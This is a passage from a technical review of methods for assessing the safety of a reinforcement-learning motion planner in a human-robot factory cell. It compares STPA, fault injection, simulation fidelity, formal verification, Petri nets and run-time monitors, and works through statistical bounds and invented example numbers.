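Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project for Hitachi whose planner is the closest to the one in the robot cell. A simulated arm moves a workpiece to a target while a worker enters the workspace in different ways. The arm's motion planner was trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers surrounded it with an "AI Safety Envelope", a set of protective, monitoring and checking functions that can intervene while it runs.

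They chose these functions by going through a generic list of AI risk factors, using the risk-management standard ISO 31000 rather than STPA. Such a list can remind engineers of known weaknesses in neural networks, but it is unlikely to lead them to the 0.4-metre threshold in the robot cell, where the danger comes from a mismatch between two controllers.

The researchers then ran 10,000 scenarios in the simulator Webots. They measured the share of scenarios that ended safely (the safety rate) and the share in which the arm completed its task (the success rate). Each protective measure raised the safety rate, and combining all of them raised it further. But the envelope intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely, which lowered the success rate. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable.

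Neither the project page nor the abstract of the underlying paper, *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026), gives either rate. A factory needs both to judge the trade-off. Suppose a planner completes 9,500 of 10,000 scenarios safely, and an envelope prevents harm in 400 of the other 500. The safety rate rises from 95 to 99 per cent. If the envelope also halts 900 of the safe runs, the success rate falls from 95 to 86 per cent. Workers might then look for ways to switch the envelope off, because it makes more than two unnecessary stops for every useful one.

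The published descriptions do not mention injected faults. Tian and colleagues tested simulated robot arms with both learned controllers and injected faults. In each run, they checked that the fault had taken effect before they assessed safety, which prevents a run with an inactive fault from counting as a pass. The table compares these projects with the RAVEN II study.

| Work | STPA | Injected faults | Learned controller | Setting |
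|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesage and Alexander | Yes | Only a disabled safety stop | No | Simulated welding cell |
| Ma and colleagues | No | Bias and noise in joint sensors | No | Simulated drilling and welding |
| Morozov and colleagues | No | No | No | Tabletop production line |
| Fraunhofer IKS | No | None described | Yes | Simulated arm and worker |
| Tian and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Simulated handling tasks |
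| Senczyszyn and colleagues | Yes | Results only for wind and obstacles | Yes | Simulated drone |
| Negri | Yes | Planned | No, only learned perception | Warehouse robots, no results yet |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Real surgical robot |

Most of the necessary parts therefore exist, but in separate simulators. A factory could start by connecting a learned planner to a fault injector like Ma and colleagues' and taking its triggers from an STPA.

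### What the simulators leave out

How much detail a simulator needs depends on the question. Lesage and Alexander's simulation had no contact physics, so it recorded a collision as soon as the arm and operator touched, whatever their speed and mass. This was enough to show that a safeguard had failed to keep them apart, but not whether the operator would be injured.

In a simple model that treats the point of contact as a spring, the peak force is

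$$F = v\sqrt{km},$$

where $v$ is the speed at contact, $k$ the stiffness and $m$ the effective mass of the arm and body part together. With invented values of 0.5 m/s, 4 kilograms and 10,000 N/m, the force is 100 newtons. If the true stiffness is 40,000 N/m, it is 200 newtons. With a limit of 150 newtons, the same run would pass or fail depending on a number that the engineers may never have measured.

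People's movement affects safety even before contact. The operator in the welding cell and the hands in Ma and colleagues' tool stay still during a run. In the robot cell, with the arm moving at 2 m/s, a threshold half a metre too small for someone walking towards the arm at 1 m/s would pass a simulated test with stationary people. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) notes that safety standards also require the analysis to cover workers' mistakes, which a search over worker behaviour can generate.

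Timing can matter just as much. Tian and colleagues measured one of their delays in calls to the controller (four) rather than in seconds. To convert this delay into a distance travelled, engineers would need to know how often the real controller runs.

Engineers can check the simulation by repeating some harmless runs on the real arm. If the arm's stopping distance differs from the simulated one by up to 5 centimetres, a simulated margin of 2 centimetres should not count as a pass.

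### Closed controllers and live equipment

The RAVEN II researchers could read and change the robot's source code. A factory that buys a robot often cannot do this with the robot's controller, so it has to inject faults at the points it can reach. VALU3S's *Applying a machine learning pipeline* describes how engineers do this for a simulated assembly process with a robot and a worker, injecting faults into network messages and the simulation's model of the robot. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) also works outside the controller, altering a robot program's movements, gripper commands and sensor readings to check whether the existing tests detect the changes.

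In the robot cell, engineers could change the planner's speed command before it reaches the arm, but they could not make the arm's own speed limiter fail if it is part of the manufacturer's closed software. To test such faults, they would need the manufacturer to provide a simulation model or run the tests itself. A corrupted message can imitate some internal faults, but a successful test with one does not show how the controller would respond to other internal faults.

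Tests on live equipment interrupt production and can damage machines. VALU3S's *Virtual stress testing a digital twin of a motor control platform* instead uses a digital twin, a simulated counterpart of a physical system, to find how long a motor can safely run without a sensor signal. *Faulty Behaviors Simulation in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems for Safety Analysis* (Tosoni, 2026) develops methods for simulating faults that span several technical domains.

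Engineers can safely test some of a learned planner's responses in the factory by running a second copy of it on the live camera images. They freeze or alter only the copy's images, and log its commands instead of sending them to the arm. The test shows how the network responds to real images, which no simulator reproduces exactly. It cannot show the whole course of an accident, because the arm does not follow the copy's wrong commands and later images do not show their effects.

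Factories that already use AI often add simpler safeguards. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a deployed inspection cell that flags low-confidence predictions before they become robot commands. The cell also has speed limits, separate zones for people and robots, and an emergency stop controlled by safety-rated hardware. The confidence check cannot catch wrong predictions with high confidence scores, which Negri lists as an unsafe control action. Injecting such predictions would show whether the remaining safeguards are enough.

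### Repeating the work after each change

Retraining can alter a planner's behaviour throughout the cell, so earlier injection results may no longer apply. Negri argues that one-time validation does not suit AI-driven robots, but frequent repetition takes a lot of work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and too slow for rapid development, and says that developers often lack the expertise to do it.

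The computing time is easier to reduce than the analysts' time. The campaign of 60,000 runs described earlier takes 500 hours on one simulator. Twenty simulators could finish it in 25 hours, but they would not tell the analyst whether the unsafe control actions are still complete. The amount of work should therefore depend on the change:

| Change in the robot cell | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the planner within the same speed limit | Tests that run the network, including new searches for faults |
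| They allow the planner to move faster | Also the safety controller's threshold, the contexts and the triggers |
| They add a second robot | The control structure and everything based on it |
| They replace the lighting | Network tests with images taken in the new light |

After retraining, engineers should repeat the runs that previously caused a hazard and also test conditions kept out of the training, choosing new ones for each version. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages at each wind level used in their tests. If they then repeated only those tests, a good result could mean that the drone had learned to handle those wind levels rather than wind in general.

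Software can automate some of the repeated analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* warns that the entries in an analysis can grow exponentially in number, and stores them as Python objects linked to the system's software so that scripts can trace them. The Stuttgart demonstrator rebuilds its risk model when someone moves a machine. *Concept* (2024), a proposal from the same field for AI-controlled robots, would automatically generate risk models from the robot's behaviour and the failure probabilities of its hardware. These tools can update an existing analysis quickly, but they do not determine whether a new robot or task has created an unlisted hazard.

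Some changes involve no software release. In one of Negri's loss scenarios, a fleet designed for 20 robots grows to 50 and the response time rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds, though no robot has failed. In another, a gradual change in lighting lowers the network's accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months. A factory that repeated its tests only after updates would miss both changes. It also needs to monitor conditions such as response time and lighting, and repeat the tests when those conditions move outside the range already tested.

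## Which hazards the combination still misses

Monitoring response times and lighting helps only if engineers know these conditions matter. Some hazards stay hidden because neither STPA nor fault injection represents their cause. The review by Morozov and colleagues is a good place to start looking for such hazards, because it rates 15 groups of methods, including STPA and fault injection, against 13 aspects of modern production systems.

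### How the review rated the two methods

Morozov and colleagues searched four databases for papers from 1995 to 2023 and found 2,199. After screening, they scored the remaining papers for relevance and quality, and 68 reached the minimum of 15 out of 17.5 points. Experts then suggested another 24, about a quarter of the final 92. The search excluded abstracts containing terms such as "logistics" and "semiconduct", so the review probably has too little on warehouses and chip factories.

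The reviewers agreed only moderately on which papers to include, with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. If each decision was either to include or exclude a paper, two reviewers would have agreed about 78 per cent of the time.

The ratings below come from the manuscript by Morozov and colleagues, which covers 92 papers. The journal version, published in January 2026, covers 95 papers and extends the literature to October 2025. A minus sign means "not advantageous", + means "applicable", ++ means "useful" and +++ means "advantageous".

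| Aspect of the production system | STPA | Fault injection |
|---|---|---|
| AI components | − | +++ |
| Autonomy (makes its own decisions) | ++ | +++ |
| Intelligence (adapts its behaviour to reach goals) | − | +++ |
| Heterogeneity (mixes software, electronics and mechanics) | ++ | + |
| Distributed and networked | − | − |
| High structural complexity (many parts and interfaces) | ++ | + |
| High behavioural complexity (many states and uses) | + | +++ |
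| Reconfigurability (accepts new modules easily) | − | ++ |
| Repurposeability (can switch to new products or tasks) | − | ++ |
| Software intensity | − | +++ |
| Time dependencies | ++ | − |
| Human in the loop | ++ | − |
| Sophisticated failure scenarios | ++ | ++ |

Neither STPA nor fault injection scores above "not advantageous" on distributed and networked systems. Both score higher than that on five other aspects. Only fault injection does on another five, including AI components, and only STPA does on time dependencies and humans in the loop.

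The two methods together cover 12 of the 13 aspects, but guided fault injection needs both to work on the same aspect, because STPA has to supply the fault and its context and the injection has to test them. By these ratings, that happens on only five aspects. Engineers can inject plenty of faults into AI components but get little help from STPA in choosing them. Where humans are in the loop, STPA can suggest how a worker might get hurt, but fault injection is a poor way to test it.

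The count would reach 13 if engineers added Petri nets, which have the top rating for distributed systems. But Petri nets have a minus for AI components, so the higher count would not mean better analysis of a learned planner.

### What the ratings rest on

Morozov and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement, using the papers and their background knowledge. They report no measure of agreement between the raters.

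Only five of the 92 papers address the review's question about AI components. Two of them, the openpilot study and the paper on BinFI (the tool that searches for critical bits), support the top rating for fault injection. The review lists no supporting fault-injection papers for intelligence, reconfigurability or repurposeability. It also lists no STPA paper to support STPA's "useful" rating for time dependencies.

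Some of the low ratings seem too harsh. STPA gets a minus for AI components, although the review lists the openpilot study, which used STPA on a system with a neural network, as an STPA paper on AI components. Fault injection gets a minus for time dependencies, although delaying a message is one of the easiest faults to inject. The table is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for missed hazards than for estimating how many there are.

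### When nothing is broken

Suppose a worker walks into the robot cell carrying a large sheet of polished metal. The sheet reflects the floor, and the planner's network classifies the area as empty. The camera, network and computer all work as built, so no injected fault corresponds to this event. Testers could approximate it by injecting a fault that removes the worker from the image, but that test would not reveal that polished metal causes the problem.

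Testers of ordinary software often check extreme values and assume that the program behaves similarly in between. Morozov and colleagues warn against this for AI because its behaviour is not guaranteed to be continuous. Most neural networks are mathematically continuous, but their output can still change steeply between tested values. A planner that slows for a worker at 0.5 metres and at 1.5 metres may still miss the same worker at 1 metre.

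The best way to look for the hazards that the combination misses is to search the inputs as well as the faults. *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023) compares fault injection with falsification, which searches for inputs that make a system violate its requirements. Falsification mainly varies the inputs, while fault injection also assumes that something in the system is faulty. The paper proposes using falsification to find inputs at the boundary of safe behaviour, then injecting faults while the system is running on those inputs.

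In the robot cell, a search without faults might find a run in which the arm stops with 3 centimetres to spare. At the closing speed of 2.1 m/s used earlier, a 50-millisecond delay would use up 10.5 centimetres, so even a small fault would turn this run into a hazard. The proposal is sensible, but it is a research plan and has not been tested. It can also only vary inputs that the simulator can produce, so someone still has to think of the metal sheet.

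### Flaws that training passes on

Comparing faulty and fault-free runs can miss a flaw in the training data, because both runs contain it. Suppose the people who labelled the training images marked each worker's position at the centre of the body. The planner learns to send the stop command when the arm is 0.8 metres from that point. A worker reaching forward can have a hand 0.7 metres closer to the arm, which leaves a gap of 0.1 metres at that moment. In the frozen-camera example, the arm needed a gap of 0.395 metres.

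The network would score well on its test images because they have the same kind of labels. A simulator that measures the true gap to the hand would reveal the hazard only if the simulated worker reaches forward.

Objectives can cause similar problems. Qi and colleagues list sparse rewards, which give the system little feedback during training, as a possible cause of a wrong braking decision. If a person enters the robot cell in one training run out of 1,000, the planner gets a lot of feedback about moving workpieces and almost none about people, even if nobody has made an obvious mistake.

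DeepSTPA, Qi and colleagues' extension of STPA, at least includes data preparation and reward design in the control structure. Engineers can then inject the expected effect of a flaw, for example by adding 0.7 metres to the planner's estimate of the gap. If they do not know the effect, they can train new planners on deliberately flawed data. For 20 suspected flaws, with five 10-hour training runs each, this takes 1,000 hours of training before the first safety test, and any flaw that nobody suspected remains untested.

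### Timing and network interactions

The frozen-camera test led to a new rule that the planner should stop the arm when its latest image is more than about 0.14 seconds old. The planner calculates an image's age by subtracting the image's timestamp from the time on its own clock. If the camera's clock is 0.1 seconds ahead of the planner's, an image that is 0.24 seconds old appears to be 0.14 seconds old. The planner accepts it, although after 0.193 seconds it is too late to stop the arm.

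Two clocks whose rates differ by 50 parts per million drift 0.1 seconds apart in about 33 minutes if nothing synchronises them. An analyst could easily overlook this drift because both clocks may be within their specifications and the control structure shows only commands and feedback.

This fault is trivial to inject once someone has thought of the clocks. The number of ways messages can interact is a harder problem. If two devices each send 10 messages, the messages can arrive in 184,756 different orders, even if each device's own messages stay in sequence. With three devices, there are about 5.6 trillion orders. Most will be harmless, but a campaign that delays one message at a time will try very few of the harmful ones.

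Formal models suit this problem better because software can explore many message orders without simulating the arm each time. *Modeling and safety analysis for collaborative safety-critical systems* (Ali, Punnekkat and Rauf, 2024) uses coloured Petri nets to model independent systems that work together, such as smart factories. The "colours" are data attached to the tokens in the net, such as which robot sent a message. Engineers could use such a model to find dangerous message orders and then inject only those into the full simulation.

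### People who get used to the machine

Workers change their behaviour in response to a machine, often over months. A fault-injection run lasts seconds or minutes, and analysts usually assume that workers behave the same way throughout the campaign.

Suppose workers enter the robot cell four times per shift, and each entry has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a hazard. Engineers install a better planner that reduces this chance to 1 in 40,000. The workers notice that the arm always slows down for them, so they stop waiting for a break in production and begin to enter 20 times per shift. The engineers would correctly find from the campaign that the planner is four times safer per entry, but the expected number of hazards per shift rises by 25 per cent, from 0.0004 to 0.0005.

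*The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) gives complacency as an example of behaviour that emerges from a combination of parts. When an AI system is very reliable and its operators are untrained and inattentive, the organisation can stop checking the AI. Testing the AI on its own would not reveal this, and better test results might even encourage it.

STPA can include the worker as a controller whose process model includes the belief that the arm will slow down for them. Engineers can then simulate workers who enter faster, more often or from another side, as in Huck's search. They cannot learn from the simulation how quickly real workers' behavior will change, so they need to count entries in the actual cell and compare the counts with those they assumed.

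### Several faults at once

A fault in a safeguard can stay hidden for a long time because the safeguard is seldom needed. For example, the safety controller in the robot cell could lose the ability to send a stop command, and nobody would notice because the planner normally stops the arm first.

Suppose the safety controller fails unnoticed once in ten years on average and a technician tests the stop function once a year. A failure then stays hidden for about half a year on average, so the controller is out of action about 5 per cent of the time. If the camera freezes at a dangerous moment twice a year, the two faults coincide about once every ten years. With monthly tests, they would coincide about once every 120 years. A fault injection campaign that starts every run with a working safety controller would find no hazard with either test interval.

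Engineers can deal with hidden failures without testing all pairs of faults, which is impossible. They can identify the runs in which the safety controller prevented a hazard, then disable the controller and repeat only those runs. If it intervened in 600 of the 60,000 runs in the campaign described earlier, testing five hidden faults would take 3,000 extra runs, or 25 hours. This shortcut works only for faults that prevent the safety controller from acting, because a fault that makes it send false commands could cause a hazard in any run.

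Formal methods may reduce the number further. Morozov and colleagues report that Bernardini, Ecker and Schlichtmann (2016) used model checking, an automatic search through a system's possible states, to find conditions that always hold in a design, and then used these conditions to speed up random fault injection. The technique requires a formal model of the design, so it suits the safety controller much better than the planner.

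### Hazards missing from the control structure

The robot's gripper holds workpieces by suction, and its air supply also serves a neighbouring cell. When the machine in that cell starts, the air pressure falls and the gripper releases a workpiece while the arm is moving at its full speed of 2 m/s. The workpiece falls from a height of 1.2 metres and lands about a metre away. A worker standing there is too far from the arm for either the planner or the safety controller to react.

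The robot cell's control structure omits the air supply, and neither of its two hazards covers a thrown workpiece. No unsafe control action involves air pressure, so guided fault injection would not target it. The usual remedy is to reserve some runs for random injection, but this helps only if the simulator includes the air supply. Engineers who left it out of the control structure probably left it out of the simulator too.

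A fault injection campaign can score 100 per cent for hazard coverage by producing every hazard on the list, even if the list is incomplete.

A second team can give some idea of how incomplete it is. Suppose two teams analyse the cell separately and find 12 and 10 loss scenarios, of which eight are the same. Together they have 14 different scenarios. If the teams worked independently and every scenario was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be

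$$\frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15.$$

This suggests at least one scenario is missing. The true number is probably higher, because two teams of engineers tend to overlook the same things. Maintenance staff and incident records from similar machines are often more useful than another team with the same training, because they can supply causes that are not in any diagram.

### What a campaign's numbers mean

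When a campaign ends without a hazard, it is tempting to report that the system is safe. Suppose each of $n$ independent runs has the same probability $p$ of a hazard. The chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 10,000 runs without a hazard, the bound is 0.03 per cent.

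The runs must be independent. If engineers take 100 recorded work cycles and inject 100 slightly different faults into each, they have 10,000 runs but only 100 examples of how people and workpieces move. For a hazard that depends mainly on those movements, the bound is closer to 3 per cent.

The bound on hazard probability also applies only to the mix of faults in the campaign. Suppose 9,900 runs had short camera freezes and 100 had long ones, all without a hazard. For long freezes alone, the bound is 3 per cent. If half the freezes in the factory are long, the overall hazard probability could be as high as about 1.5 per cent, 50 times the 0.03 per cent bound calculated from all 10,000 runs.

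Runs from before engineers retrained the planner do not count towards $n$, because they tested the old one.

### From a probability to a frequency

A probability per fault does not say how often a hazard will occur. For that, engineers need to know how often each fault happens:

$$f_{\text{hazard}} = \sum_i \lambda_i \, P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{fault } i),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the frequency of fault $i$. If the camera freezes ten times a day and the probability of a hazard is 0.0003 per freeze, a hazard occurs about once every 333 days. Even 10,000 clean runs are therefore compatible with roughly one hazard a year.

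Engineers would need almost 11 million clean runs to support a claim of fewer than one hazard in 1,000 years at the same freeze rate. At 30 seconds each, these runs would take more than ten years on one simulator.

Runs with STPA triggers need another factor, because the trigger guarantees that the dangerous context is present. If $C_i$ is the context for fault $i$ and the fault leads to a hazard only in that context, then

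$$f_{\text{hazard}} = \sum_i \lambda_i \, P(C_i \mid \text{fault } i)\, P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{fault } i, C_i).$$

Suppose 20 per cent of triggered freezes end in a hazard, and the worker is close to the moving arm 5 per cent of the time. With ten freezes a day at random times, the expected frequency is $10 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ hazards a day. An engineer who left out how often the worker is close to the arm would estimate two a day.

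Fault injection can estimate the conditional probabilities, but $\lambda_i$ is usually unknown. Manufacturers and reliability handbooks publish failure rates for components, but Morozov and colleagues point out that these are averages over many operating conditions. The published rates also seldom distinguish between types of failure. A handbook might list one failure per 100,000 hours for a sensor without specifying whether the sensor freezes, drifts or stops sending data. If 1 per cent of failures are freezes, the sensor freezes once in 10 million hours on average, but if half are, it freezes once in 200,000. The expected frequency of a hazard caused by freezing therefore differs by a factor of 50, and more careful fault injection would not reduce that difference.

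One of the handbooks they name, the US military's MIL-HDBK-217F, dates from 1991 and does not cover how often a network will overlook a worker. When a network does so, there may be no fault to count, only a rate at which it receives images it cannot handle, and that rate depends on the factory.

More detailed risk models do not solve the problem. According to Morozov and colleagues, a more complex model represents the system better but needs more input data, so errors in the data affect it more. They suggest using AI to detect anomalies in running systems and storing those anomalies to build larger datasets. This would be straightforward for the camera, since software can log every repeated image and its duration. A network's mistakes are much harder to log when the system does not detect them.

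### Scenario testing and formal verification

Scenario testing, in which engineers vary the people, objects and lighting without injecting a fault, is the most direct complement to the combination for finding functional insufficiencies. There is reasonably good evidence that it finds hazards. In Huck's robot-cell simulations, for example, a search found a route around a working sensor mat.

There is much less evidence on how many real situations such tests cover. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of unusual situation and each occurs once in ten years on average, so that something unusual happens about 100 times a year. If engineers test 200 of these situations, untested ones will still occur about 80 times a year. Engineers therefore have reason to test the common situations first, but the rare ones can add up to most of the exposure.

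Formal verification of a network aims to prove a property of its output for every input in a range. Suppose a small network calculates the arm's speed as $2\max(0, D - 0.4)$, where $D$ is the gap in metres. If $D$ is between 0.7 and 0.9, then $\max(0, D - 0.4)$ is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the speed is between 0.6 and 1 m/s. This calculation covers infinitely many gaps, which no number of test runs could do.

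The method becomes less precise as networks grow. Suppose one unit calculates $3D$, another calculates $2D$, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The true result is $D$, which is between 0.7 and 0.9. A verifier that tracks only each unit's range treats the two units as independent, so it gets a range from $2.1 - 1.8 = 0.3$ to $2.7 - 1.4 = 1.3$. After many layers, the range may be too wide to prove that a safe network is safe. More exact methods avoid some of this widening but take more computing time.

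A more basic problem with a camera-based planner is that nobody can write "a worker is within 0.8 metres" as a range of pixel values. Engineers may be able to prove that the planner outputs the same speed for slightly darker versions of a particular image, but this doesn't prove that it recognises every worker.

The ratings by Morozov and colleagues reflect these limits. They give formal verification only a single plus for AI components and describe traditional formal methods as generally ineffective for AI software, though several groups are working on the problem. They also describe a method that models robots trained by reinforcement learning as a Markov chain, which specifies the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and uses it to calculate how dependable the robots are. This avoids analysing the network's weights, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

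For the robot cell, verifying the safety controller would be more productive. Engineers could prove that it stops the arm in time for any speed the planner might command up to 2 m/s. The proof would cover every mistake the planner can make within that limit, whatever its cause. The controller would need a larger stopping threshold, 1.1 metres for a worker walking at 1 m/s, and the proof would still assume that the distance sensor and brakes work.

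### STPA with Petri nets

*Collision hazard Modeling and Analysis in a multi-mobile robots system transportation task* (Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues, 2023) combines STPA with a stochastic Petri net to add the frequencies that STPA leaves out. In its case study, two mobile robots carry toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals around a small oil and gas laboratory where people also work. The robots coordinate with each other instead of following a central controller.

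STPA identifies the scenarios that could lead to a collision. The researchers then model the robots' normal and faulty behaviour as a Petri net and simulate it many times with random delays to estimate how often collisions occur. They conclude that problems with control, communication, power and sensor information are the main obstacles to safe operation.

A Petri net is well suited to filling the gap in distributed systems because it can represent two robots waiting for each other or acting on an old message. It still needs fault frequencies as inputs. A neural network's failure to detect a person would appear as a transition with an assigned probability, but that probability can't be derived from the Petri net.

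In the robot cell, engineers could use fault injection to measure how often a frozen image leads to a hazard, then apply the result to the Petri net's transition from "camera frozen" to "arm too close". The net would combine this with the timing of the worker's visits and the state of the safety controller to calculate how often the hazard occurs. Confirming that frequency would still require records of near-collisions from real robots.

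### Monitors while the system runs

Run-time monitors are meant to catch situations that tests missed. Qi and colleagues list work that combines STPA with monitors at several levels of a system. Morozov and colleagues describe a framework that switches from a learned controller to a predefined corrective one based on a defined safe region. Monitors prevented some but not all of the hazards in the tests described earlier, and Fraunhofer's safety envelope also interrupted some safe runs.

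Flehmig and colleagues argue that adding a monitor can also increase the risk. Their case study is a system for filling ships with liquid hydrogen, in which an AI predicts whether the gas will become flammable within 200 seconds. Operators can use the warning to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. In a conventional risk calculation, monitoring the AI and checking its inputs makes the system safer, because the AI misses fewer dangerous releases. But operators then have more to understand, and the AI, the monitor and their own judgement may disagree.

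To account for this, Flehmig and colleagues multiply the usual set of risk triplets by a factor between 0 and 2 that represents how well the technology, operators and organisation fit together. They have no tested way of measuring the factor and say their case study does not formally validate it. A single factor is also too crude, because a confusing monitor might make one scenario more likely and another less likely. The warning is still plausible, and it applies to any safeguard that relies on people to interpret an alarm.

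False alarms are a large part of the difficulty. Suppose a monitor in the robot cell detects 95 per cent of unfamiliar images and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of familiar ones. The planner receives 72,000 images an hour. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the monitor detects about seven unfamiliar images an hour and raises about 720 false alarms.

Waiting for ten suspicious images in a row would remove many of the false alarms, but it takes almost half a second, and the planner in the frozen-camera example had only 0.193 seconds. Engineers can measure this trade-off by inserting unfamiliar images into ordinary simulated runs and recording needless stops and late ones. The results apply only to the images inserted, so someone outside the team that built the monitor should choose them.
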